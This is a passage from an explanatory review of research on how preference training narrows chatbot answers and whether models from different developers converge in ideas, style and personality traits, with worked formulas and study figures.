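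Suppose a model can give two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and one wrong answer, C, with a probability of 0.2. Zhu and colleagues' formulas give the following changes to the internal scores from which the model calculates these probabilities.

| What happens | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives A and earns a reward | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
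| Model gives C and gets a penalty | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 |

Suppose a problem has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. Rewarding A lowers the probability of B, even though B is also correct, and lowers it by more than the probability of C. If the model happens to give A several times in a row, B could become too rare to recover. Penalising C raises the probabilities of A and B in proportion to how likely each already was. Once the model stops making mistakes on the problem, penalties have no further effect, but rewards keep reinforcing whichever correct answer it gives.

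When the model was trained on penalties alone, its performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps. Training that combined penalties with rewards, but counted rewards only a tenth as much, didn't have this problem.

Rewards didn't always reduce variety when a model also received penalties. A second model, Qwen3-4B, solved 98.2% of the MATH problems with 64 attempts at each after training with a standard method that used both rewards and penalties, and 98.0% after training with penalties alone.

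#### Does this apply to warmth?

A wrong answer to a maths problem is wrong for everyone, so a penalty can remove it without harming anyone. But if a terse interview answer is penalised, the model loses something that 40% of raters wanted. Penalties would preserve variety among the answers that nobody marks down, but there may be few of those when raters disagree about what makes an answer good. Zhu and colleagues say it is still an open question how their methods would work on subjective tasks.

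Training on penalties alone can also be difficult in practice, because preference training with a reward model often subtracts the average score of a batch of answers from each answer's score. An answer that scores 7 is then effectively rewarded in a batch that averages 5 and penalised in a batch that averages 8.

More recent research on penalties still concentrates on reasoning. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning, so that another model can learn from them. It cites a finding that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. Near misses are fairly easy to identify in maths, but there is no obvious equivalent for an answer that is slightly too warm.

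In the voting models, a heavier penalty brought rival chatbots closer together, whereas here penalties kept one model's answers varied. Both could be true, because how much one model's answers vary is separate from how much rivals differ.

### Does narrowing remove only poor answers?

Base models give many wrong or incoherent answers, and these can differ widely from one another. Training that removes errors will therefore reduce variety, but few people would object to that loss. Karouzos and colleagues report that *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found more variety among the high-quality answers of preference-trained models.

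Karouzos and colleagues tested this explanation on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety again among only the correct answers. The results varied by task. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained, so removing errors explained little of it. On a set of programming problems, 38% remained, so removing errors explained most of the loss.

Stories are harder to judge because they have no correct answer. After training, both the Think and the Instruct model wrote stories that an automated rater preferred to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But the number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Each reader gets a better story but would have to read several to notice how similar they are.

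The argument that training removes only poor answers holds for warmth only if raters agree on which answers are poor. If we define quality by majority vote and 60% of raters prefer warm answers, then terse answers count as poor and removing them looks like an improvement. To separate quality from taste, we would have to ask people who like terse answers whether the removed answers were any good.

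### Getting variety back by asking

Narrowing affects the answers a model gives by default, but the model may still be able to give others. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a simple way to test this. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. A narrowed model gives its most typical response to either prompt, but the most typical response to a request for five jokes is a varied list.

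In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking directly. It recovered about 67% of the base model's diversity, so a good deal of the variety had survived training. More capable models benefited more.

Asking for probabilities may contribute little to this method's effect. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for all the possible answers, and found that it did about as well or worse. On a set of simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% with the request for probabilities. When the system prompt, which sets a model's behaviour for a whole conversation, contained the same instructions, the figures were 76.3% and 77.6%.

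Other attempts to recover variety have worked less well. Murthy and colleagues tried making models' choices more random and giving them different personas, but neither produced human-like diversity. Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered. This made the models less accurate on hard tasks and, in almost all cases, did not make their answers more varied.

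Asking for a list also means the user has to choose an answer. Someone who prefers terse answers can pick one from five, if at least one is terse. But most people ask a question once and read the answer they get, and raters usually judge those answers too. The model's default therefore still determines what most users see and what the next round of ratings can reward.

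## How alike are models from different developers?

A narrow default would matter less if it differed between developers' models, because users could find variety by switching chatbots. Researchers test this by giving several developers' models the same prompts and comparing the answers. They have found that models often offer the same ideas but differ more in presentation and in traits such as playfulness.

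### The same ideas

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended prompts that people had typed into a chatbot, and chose 100 for close study. Three people checked each one, and a majority considered 89 of the 100 open-ended. The researchers tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, with settings that made its choice of words fairly random.

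The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, where 1 means as alike as possible. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, these last two models both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Another pair of models produced the same motto word for word, but Alibaba made both, so the motto isn't evidence that models from different developers are alike.

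When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took the answers from 43 of the original models and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of these answers and weaving in 3.3%. The researchers also gave almost the same request to 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers.

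So both sets of models mostly gave one idea and occasionally gave others. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it is a poor guide to the rest. Much of the remaining variety came from five of the 15 models, which often offered several metaphors instead of one. Rivers appeared in 85.1% of the answers that gave a single metaphor. These models differed more in whether they gave one metaphor or several than in which metaphor they put first.

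### What does a similarity of 0.71 mean?

The scores in *Artificial Hivemind* come from an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. We can picture the list as an arrow. The embedding model's training gives texts with related meanings arrows that point in similar directions, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

$$\text{similarity} = \cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

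Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. A score of 0.71 corresponds to 45 degrees, and 0.82 to 35 degrees. Jiang and colleagues give these scores as percentages, but a similarity of 71% doesn't mean that two answers share 71% of their words or ideas.

A similarity score is only informative when compared with another score. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, though in a revised version of their paper they call this "not a matched baseline". Most of these pairs answer different prompts, so they have no topic in common. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be much more alike.

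Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea, and 0.72 when a clustering program grouped them by their embeddings. The least similar pairs of models in *Artificial Hivemind*, at 0.71, were about as close as two answers with different ideas, while the most similar pairs, at 0.82, were clearly closer.

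Even this small range of scores could cover large differences in how often two models share an idea. Suppose two answers with the same idea score 0.85 on average and two with different ideas score 0.71. Two models whose answers average 0.71 would then never share an idea, two that average 0.78 would share one half of the time, and two that average 0.82 would share one almost 80% of the time. The figure of 0.85 is made up for this example.

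Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison could also make models look less alike than they are. The answers with different ideas also came from models, so any style that all models share would raise their similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues still found some similarity beyond that level. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 under one setting, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. But each pair in the 61.2% figure came from a single model, so this is better evidence of narrowing than of convergence.

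Jiang and colleagues also compared models more directly. For each prompt, they pooled all 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. All 50 would come from one model if each model's answers formed a separate group, while Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if nothing distinguished the models. By this measure, the models overlapped but were closer to distinct than to interchangeable.

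#### What embeddings miss

Embedding scores capture little about how answers are written. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate how alike the two answers were in each of 90 pairs, with three people rating each pair. The raters judged overall likeness first, and later judged meaning and form separately. Likeness in meaning had the largest effect on their overall ratings, but likeness in form also had an independent effect.

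The researchers compared these ratings with embedding scores using *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two measures put everything in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.42 for meaning and 0.14 for form, and the latter could be due to chance. Scores from matching the answers sentence by sentence agreed better with people's ratings of meaning, with a correlation of 0.61. One pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated it 2 out of 5 for overall likeness and 1 out of 5 for form.

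A warm answer and a neutral answer about job interviews could therefore score as very similar if they gave the same advice. If every developer's model gave that advice, an embedding study would find the models alike even if they differed greatly in warmth.

### Alike compared with whom?

People also repeat each other when they answer the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that comparing time to a river is an ancient human habit, so models that do it might only be reflecting what people write. To tell whether models are unusually alike, researchers also need answers from people.

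*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 models with answers that volunteers had written for OpenAssistant, a project that gathered conversations for training chatbots. The comparison used 390 prompts in 13 languages. The models came from five families, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. All have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them, and most date from 2024 and 2025.

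| Who gave the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.657 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| The same model twice | 0.857 |

Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of the 13 languages, and less alike in Basque. The many pairs from a single developer don't explain the models' similarity, because every pairing of two model families averaged at least 0.717. A few pairs of models varied more than people, but each included a very small model whose answers were incoherent in some languages.

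The models' answers were also about four times as long as the volunteers'. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, a single model's answers were still more alike than different people's. They didn't repeat this check for pairs of different models, so length could account for some of that gap.

#### How many answers per person?

Each model answered every prompt 50 times, but each prompt had only about three human answers, each from a different person. This imbalance doesn't bias an average over pairs. It does make the human figure less precise for any one prompt, though averaging over 390 prompts helps. Some other measures would be misleading, such as the share of phrases that are unique. That share falls as the number of answers grows, so 50 answers would look more repetitive than three even if the same people had written them.

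Whether the pairs are of the same kind matters more. Comparing one model's repeated answers with answers from several people makes the model look very repetitive, but one person answering repeatedly might repeat themselves too. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that many people consult the same model when they might otherwise have heard from many different people. This fairly measures what society could lose. To find out whether developers' models have converged, the fair comparison is between answers from different models and answers from different people, which gives 0.750 for the models and 0.657 for the people.

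Repeated answers also make it possible to separate narrowing from convergence. If distance means 1 minus the similarity, the average distance between answers from models A and B splits exactly into two parts:

$$D_{AB} = \frac{D_A + D_B}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|\mu_A - \mu_B|^2$$

Here $D_A$ is the average distance between two of model A's own answers to a prompt, and $\mu_A$ is the average of its arrows after each is scaled to length 1. The last term is the difference between the two models' typical answers. In Davey and colleagues' data, the average distance between different models was 0.250, of which 0.143 was the models' own variation and 0.107 was the difference between their typical answers. So asking the same model again would give a user 57% as much variety as asking a second model.

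The formula also shows that two models' answers can become more alike on average because each model's own answers vary less, even if the two models' typical answers stay just as far apart. A study that takes one answer from each model can't distinguish this from convergence. The human figure has the same problem because each volunteer answered once, so nobody knows how much of the 0.343 distance between people's answers reflects lasting differences between them.

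#### People who weren't given a task

Volunteers who write answers for a chatbot project follow instructions, which could make them more alike than people usually are. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, avoided this by using passages that people had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents. They asked 18 models from 11 developers, released between 2024 and 2026, to rank every sentence in each document by importance, and kept the top fifth of each ranking.

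In a typical document with 70 sentences, each reader or model has 14 picks. Two readers had 4.1 picks in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Some of this overlap comes from favouring the same parts of a document or sentences of a similar length. After allowing for that, the readers shared 0.6 more picks than expected and the two models shared 2.8 more. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 were unusually similar, though. The median pair of models shared about 1.3 more picks than expected.

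The comparison still favours the models in one respect, because a model's picks are the sentences it ranked highest, while readers don't rank their highlights. If a reader had marked too many sentences, the researchers kept a random selection. When they chose the models' picks in the same way, the excess for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 2.8 sentences to about 1.7. This halved the gap between the models and the readers, though the models' excess was still three times the readers'.

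The models had also all received the same instruction, while the readers had received none. To estimate how much this mattered, Nakayashiki and Watanabe asked a model to predict what a reader would highlight, instead of ranking sentences by importance. The new picks agreed with the model's original ones only 39% as strongly as picks from a repeat of the original task did. A common goal could therefore explain a good deal of the agreement between models. Even so, the model's new and original picks agreed more than twice as much as two readers' picks did.

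New human baselines are becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered answers to three prompts online, but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

All of these baselines measure how much people vary in what they write or highlight. For a contested quality dimension, we would also want to know how much people vary in what they like to read, because the spatial models predict positions from people's ideal points. If everyone wrote tersely but half of them preferred to read warm answers, uniformly terse AI models would match human writing but serve half of the readers badly.

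### Similar content, different presentation

Qiu and colleagues compared models on 25 measures, covering meaning, wording, grammar, layout and emotion. They tested 18 models released between 2024 and 2026 on 279 open-ended prompts, after removing any instructions about style. Each model gave at least 30 usable answers to every prompt. The table shows some of the results. A larger distance means that answers are less alike. The measures have different units, so distances can only be compared within a row.

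| Measure | Distance within one model | Distance between models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 1.7 |
| Content, matched sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 1.2 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.086 | 0.132 | 1.5 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 2.2 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 3.1 |
| Stock closings | 0.100 | 0.304 | 3.0 |
| Stock openings | 0.068 | 0.324 | 4.8 |
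| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 5.1 |

Someone who asked a second model would get fairly similar content, but probably with a different length, opening and layout. The embedding row also splits in almost the same way as Davey and colleagues' figures, with variation within each model again making up 57% of the distance between models.

Qiu and colleagues summarise each measure with a score that also takes account of random pairs of answers, drawn from all the prompts and models:

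$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

A score of 1 means switching models makes no more difference than asking the same model again, and a score of 0 means answers from different models are as far apart as random pairs. Embeddings scored 0.91, the highest of the 25 measures, while openings scored 0.12 and closings 0.10. The low scores are partly a result of the formula. With 18 models, most random pairs come from two different models. If a habit hardly depends on the prompt, random pairs are therefore about as far apart as pairs from different models, and the score is close to 0 even if the models differ very little. The ratios in the table don't have this problem.

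Emotional intensity is probably the closest of these measures to warmth, and models were fairly alike on it. But it doesn't reliably indicate friendliness, since a calm answer can also be friendly. Models differed a lot in their openings and closings, which might also carry warmth, for example by greeting the user or offering more help. Qiu and colleagues measured whether such habits matched but didn't rate how warm they were, so their study doesn't show where the models fall on the warmth line.

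#### Analogies and dates

Other tests of content also show that some pairs of models are more alike than others. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write creative analogies that drew on diverse subjects, but ten analogies from the same model usually fell into only two or three groups by subject. For example, models repeatedly used books and quiet rivers in analogies for a text that began "Don't judge a person".

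The study compared five commercial models using MAUVE, a measure of how far two collections of text overlap, where 1 means they are indistinguishable. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72, which the researchers call an overwhelming overlap. But Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to choose different subjects from GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The 0.72 score is hard to interpret without a score for two batches from the same model, or for two groups of people.

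*Are all LLMs the same?* (Kayser-Bril, 2025) describes a small journalistic experiment that repeatedly asked the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok then available for 200 dates in world history, and counted how many events two lists had in common. Two lists from ChatGPT shared 18 events out of 100 on average, while a list from ChatGPT and one from Gemini shared 14. Grok's lists differed slightly more from those of the other two models. So switching from ChatGPT to Gemini changed the list only a little more than asking ChatGPT again.

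Kayser-Bril was more struck by what the lists left out. Hundreds of them included the fall of Rome in 476, but none of the roughly 70,000 entries mentioned the fall of Angkor in 1431. Two lists can share few events and still draw on the same limited set of events, which counting the shared ones won't reveal.

### Are newer models more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. It grouped the models into nine periods and measured the embedding distance between models from different developers within each period. The models took a standard creativity test, which asks for unusual uses of an object such as a shoe, and answered the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*.

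On the creativity test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the open-ended prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, with a randomly chosen model for each developer in each period, and the trend was downward every time. But they took only one answer from each model per prompt, so the fall could come from models converging, each model's own answers becoming less varied, or both.

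Narrowing is likely part of the explanation, based on data from Qiu and colleagues, who compared releases from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five families of open-weight models. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed clearly. Differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed clearly, as in several rows of this table.

| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
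|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10% |
| Content, matched sentence by sentence | +10% |
| Use of lists | −40% |
| Length in characters | +32% |
| Stock openings | +85% |
| Stock closings | +169% |

Like Patel and colleagues, they found that embeddings had become more similar. But the content of individual sentences had become less similar, as had openings and closings. A developer's model was therefore becoming easier to recognise by its style, even as its answers covered more of the same topics as other developers' models. These results come from five models a year, mostly small, and the models' sizes and designs also changed between releases.

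In the highlighting study, newer models agreed with each other much more than older ones did. Excess agreement, as a share of each model's picks, was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. Between two readers, it was 0.040. However, more of the 2026 models were large commercial ones, so the rise might be due to size. The smallest models agreed with each other only about as much as readers did.

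Nakayashiki and Watanabe added GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, which came out after their main analysis. The added models' median agreement with the leading models in the original group was 0.224, slightly above the 0.203 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Their agreement with readers was between 0.029 and 0.042, no higher than one reader's agreement with another. So the newer models also picked the same sentences as their rivals. None of the studies described here includes a model released after July 2026.

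### Do models share a personality?

The most relevant study compares models' character traits rather than their ideas. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) tested nine models available in early 2026, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2. It used a list of 144 traits, such as structured, poetic and foolish.

In each trial, the researchers gave a model two traits from the list and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered a user's message. A judge, the base model GLM-4.5 Air, read the answer and decided which trait the model had chosen. Each model completed 10,256 trials, so each trait appeared in about 140 of them. The researchers converted the results into *Elo scores*, best known from chess, in which a trait gains points when it is chosen over another. These scores let them rank all 144 traits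 for each model.

The models' rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.763 across all 36 pairs. The correlation was lowest for Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini (0.636) and highest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 (0.906).

But the models agreed much more on some traits than on others. The researchers calculated how much each trait's rank varied across the nine models (its standard deviation), then sorted the traits by average rank.

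| Traits | Average spread in rank | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most expressed | 9.2 places | Structured, methodical |
| Middle (ranks 51 to 100) | 22.5 places | Poetic, contemplative, playful |
| Least expressed | 15.7 places | Foolish, sycophantic |

Some of this pattern comes from averaging ranks. A trait can have an average rank near 1 only if almost every model ranks it near the top, whereas an average near 72 can come from agreement or from models at opposite extremes. If models ranked the traits at random, the typical spread would be about 42 places. The spread in the middle group was about half that, so even there the models agreed more than chance would predict. But the spread was 36.8 places for "poetic" and 31.1 for "playful", so a model's ranking of most other traits is little help in guessing where it ranks these two.

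Models agreed more on what to express than on what to avoid, and arithmetic doesn't explain the difference. Krishna and colleagues suggest that training may be better at strengthening traits than at suppressing them. That would be relevant to the effect of penalties, but they compared finished models and didn't test how training had shaped them.

#### Why the middle traits matter most

Most people want a chatbot to be methodical, and hardly anyone wants it to be foolish, so agreement between models on these traits is no better evidence of convergence than matching accuracy scores. The nine models differed most in how playful and poetic they were. People disagree about whether they want these traits, as they do about warmth, so if ratings pushed models towards one position on contested traits, the models should have been similar on these.

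A high average correlation can hide this completely. Suppose two models rank ten traits. They agree on the top three and the bottom three, but put the four in the middle in exactly opposite orders. The rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times (3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 3^2)}{10 \times (10^2 - 1)} = 0.88$$

This is higher than the average in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, although the two models disagree as much as possible about the middle traits.

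The differences did have limits. All nine models ranked a group of "assistant" traits, such as systematic and precise, above a group of "creative" ones, such as poetic and playful. They varied in how far apart the two groups were. Creative traits averaged 757 points for GPT-5.1, but came close to the neutral score of 1,000 for the models from xAI, Alibaba and Mistral. On the usual Elo scale, a trait with 757 points would win about 20% of its contests against a neutral one. (The study also found that GPT-5.1 was more structured and less poetic than the older GPT-4o.)

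#### How far can we trust the rankings?

Krishna and colleagues often used smaller or cheaper versions to save money, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. They expect the results to carry over to larger models in the same families, but didn't check. In the highlighting study, larger models agreed more on which sentences to choose. If character follows the same pattern, developers' flagship models might be more alike than these nine.

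All the verdicts also came from one judge. The researchers chose a base model because preference training could give a judge preferences of its own, though they acknowledge that base models without any such training are hard to find. If the judge could not reliably recognise a trait, its verdicts on that trait would be close to random, which would pull the trait's score towards neutral and its rank towards the middle. Scores near neutral may also be close together, so a small error could move a trait by many places. Some of the disagreement about middle-ranked traits could therefore be noise, and testing the same model twice or using a second judge would show how much.

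The method also measures which trait a model adopts in a single reply when told to choose between two, an instruction ordinary users don't give. A rank compares a trait with the other 143 in the same model, so it doesn't measure how strongly the model shows that trait on a scale from 0 to 1. Playful could rank 60th in two models even if one joked in most of its everyday answers and the other hardly ever did.

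## Do raters cause the likeness, or do shared data and goals?

Models can resemble each other for reasons other than ratings. Jiang and colleagues suggested that developers might share data or train on text that other developers' models had written, but left the causes to future research. Leading developers rarely publish their training data, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that change one part of an open model's training at a time.

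### What would each cause predict?

| Possible cause | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| Developers train on much of the same text | Base models are alike before anyone rates their answers |
| Developers train on answers from other developers' models | Likeness appears when a model imitates example answers, and it takes after whichever model wrote them |
| Developers use the same preference data or similar raters | Different base models grow more alike when they learn from the same ratings, and one base model turns out differently when the raters change |
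| Developers follow similar safety rules | Models are most alike on sensitive requests |
| Developers use the same automated rater | Models share that rater's biases, including ones that people don't have |

Safety rules could explain why models refuse the same requests, but not why they compare time to a river. Researchers could test the effect of safety rules by checking whether models' responses are more alike on sensitive prompts than on harmless ones, but nobody seems to have isolated this effect yet.

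The causes can also combine. If ratings make one developer's model warm and a second developer trains a model on its answers, the second model becomes warm too, even if the second developer never collected any ratings.

### Are base models already alike?

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested three base models from different developers. Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers gave each one the start of an answer, which began "Sure! Happy to help" and introduced a metaphor about a topic. They collected 100 endings per topic from each model. The table shows each model's most common comparison and how often it appeared.

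| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

All three base models had the same favourite metaphor for doubt, the same one for language, and related ones for hope. Base models aren't trained on ratings, so ratings can't have caused this likeness directly. But two of the three preferred a thief to a river as a metaphor for time, whereas finished models overwhelmingly choose the river. Later training therefore seems to affect which of several familiar metaphors a model prefers.

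The opening words "Sure! Happy to help" also made the endings less varied. Without them, Llama compared time to things like a rubber band and a worm. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its training text may have contained more examples of instructions and answers. If some of that text came from earlier chatbots, even a base model could have picked up habits that ratings had helped to create.

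The researchers also trained the Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the five topics. This was enough to bring out a clear favourite comparison for four of the topics. They then added one metaphor per topic. The favourite's share rose to between 48% and 92% when the added metaphor used it, while the sixth most common comparison reached a share of 1% to 12% when the metaphor used that instead. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect.

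Fortier and colleagues conclude that example answers amplify a model's existing preferences but don't introduce new ones. Another of their results weakens this conclusion, because the model did learn the implausible comparison for time after seeing it only five to seven times in a thousand examples. Developers' own datasets are far larger.

Other studies disagree about how much pretraining determines a model's behaviour. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained models on each other's instruction data and measured their cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those found in people. Models that shared a base model still resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes more of the repetition in models' answers to later training, and finds that the effect varies greatly between model families.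 After this training, Qwen3-14B gave an average of about 3.6 distinct answers when asked a question ten times, while a Mistral model gave 7.9. However, the models differed in size, and the only base model in the comparison was Qwen's, which gave 9.3.

None of this shows whether base models are equally warm. A base model tends to continue in the style of the text it receives, so an opening like "Sure! Happy to help" tends to produce a warm continuation. Shared pretraining therefore explains the models' similar ideas better than their similar manner.

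### Learning from other models' answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models' stances on 11 contested topics, including immigration and abortion. They asked 550 questions and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

Researchers trained Llama and Qwen base models to imitate answers from one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca contains artificial tasks and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. The models' stances shifted towards the most common stance in the dataset they imitated. On immigration, WildChat raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral stance by 38 percentage points. Alpaca raised that probability by only 1 point,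 but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 15 points.

When models were trained on WildChat, most of the change came within the first tenth of training. Two developers who used these conversations could therefore end up with similarly neutral models before collecting any ratings of their own. But GPT-3.5's neutrality may have come partly from preference training, in which case the developers would be copying the effects of OpenAI's ratings.

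Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's models and some of Alibaba's were unusually similar to models from other families. For OpenAI's models, this could be because other developers trained on the models' answers or because the models gave the most conventional answers, so it isn't strong evidence of copying.

### Different models, same ratings

Identical ratings don't necessarily make two models alike. In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer warm answers. Model A might start by giving warm answers 50% of the time and model B 20%. If both developers use the same reward model, training to the optimum multiplies both models' odds of a warm answer by the same factor, so A still gives them more often than B.

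| Restraint (β) | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 33 points |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% | About 5 points |

Model A's odds of giving a warm answer are four times model B's in every row. With a strong restraint, the shared ratings make both models warmer but no more alike. With a weak restraint, both models give warm answers nearly all the time, and the remaining difference is hard to see.

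Developers who train on the same ratings may also end up with different reward models, because they usually build a reward model by further training a language model, and they may start from different ones. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They also describe an earlier experiment with two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

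Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap shrank for about the first third of training, then levelled off. Overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons, but that many still didn't close the gap between Qwen and either of the others.

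Another pair of reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method preserved more of the original models. Shared ratings therefore seem to make reward models more alike, but often leave differences between them. These results mostly concern single words, so they don't show how different the chatbots' ordinary answers would be.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tested something closer to warmth. A model read, for example, that someone had baked a cake and that the speaker privately rated it from one to five stars. The model then chose which of eight phrases the speaker would use. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind and making a particular impression.

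The researchers trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on each of two datasets. Both models gave more weight to kindness after training on the human ratings in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, than after training on the automated ratings in UltraFeedback, which made them give more weight to information. But Qwen generally remained more focused on information than Llama whichever dataset was used, and the researchers concluded that the choice of base model mattered more than the choice of ratings. Both models had already been through their developers' instruction training, so some of the lasting difference may come from that stage rather than from pretraining.

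### One model, different raters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) kept the starting model the same and varied whose feedback it was trained on. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' feedback. White raters' feedback led to scores 0.046 higher than Black raters' feedback. Toxicity was 0.035 lower with women's feedback than with men's. The effects were small but consistent across seven models.

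The choice of raters can therefore change a trait related to warmth. If developers all hire similar mixes of people, this effect would mostly not show up in comparisons between their models, even though ratings had influenced every model. A developer would have to try a different group of raters to discover it.

Ratings can also influence some traits more easily than others. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback usually took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style, so preference training gave models little information about which stances to favour. The researchers call the resulting changes minimal, although support on climate change rose by 20 percentage points with one training method and 27 with another.

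The same ratings might affect warmth more than political slant, since the answers did differ in tone, but the study didn't measure warmth. Researchers could test this by training several developers' base models on several groups' ratings, then scoring the warmth of the models' ordinary answers. No one seems to have run that experiment yet.

### Why do human raters disagree?

Ratings would do less to make models alike if developers preserved the disagreements between raters. Zhang and colleagues, who found frequent disagreement in two collections of ratings in their 2024 study, also looked for the causes. Apart from length and errors, these included layout (20% of the disagreements they read in one collection and 32% in the other), ambiguous requests (20% and 22%) and taste in creative writing (14% and 22%). In one ambiguous request, a person asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server.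 One answer described the server's qualities, and the other played the part by displaying a command prompt.

Reward models hardly reflected these disagreements, even when they trained on every vote. In the first collection, models trained on the majority's choices gave their preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning when raters had agreed and 80% when raters had split. For models trained on every vote, the figures were 67% and 66%.

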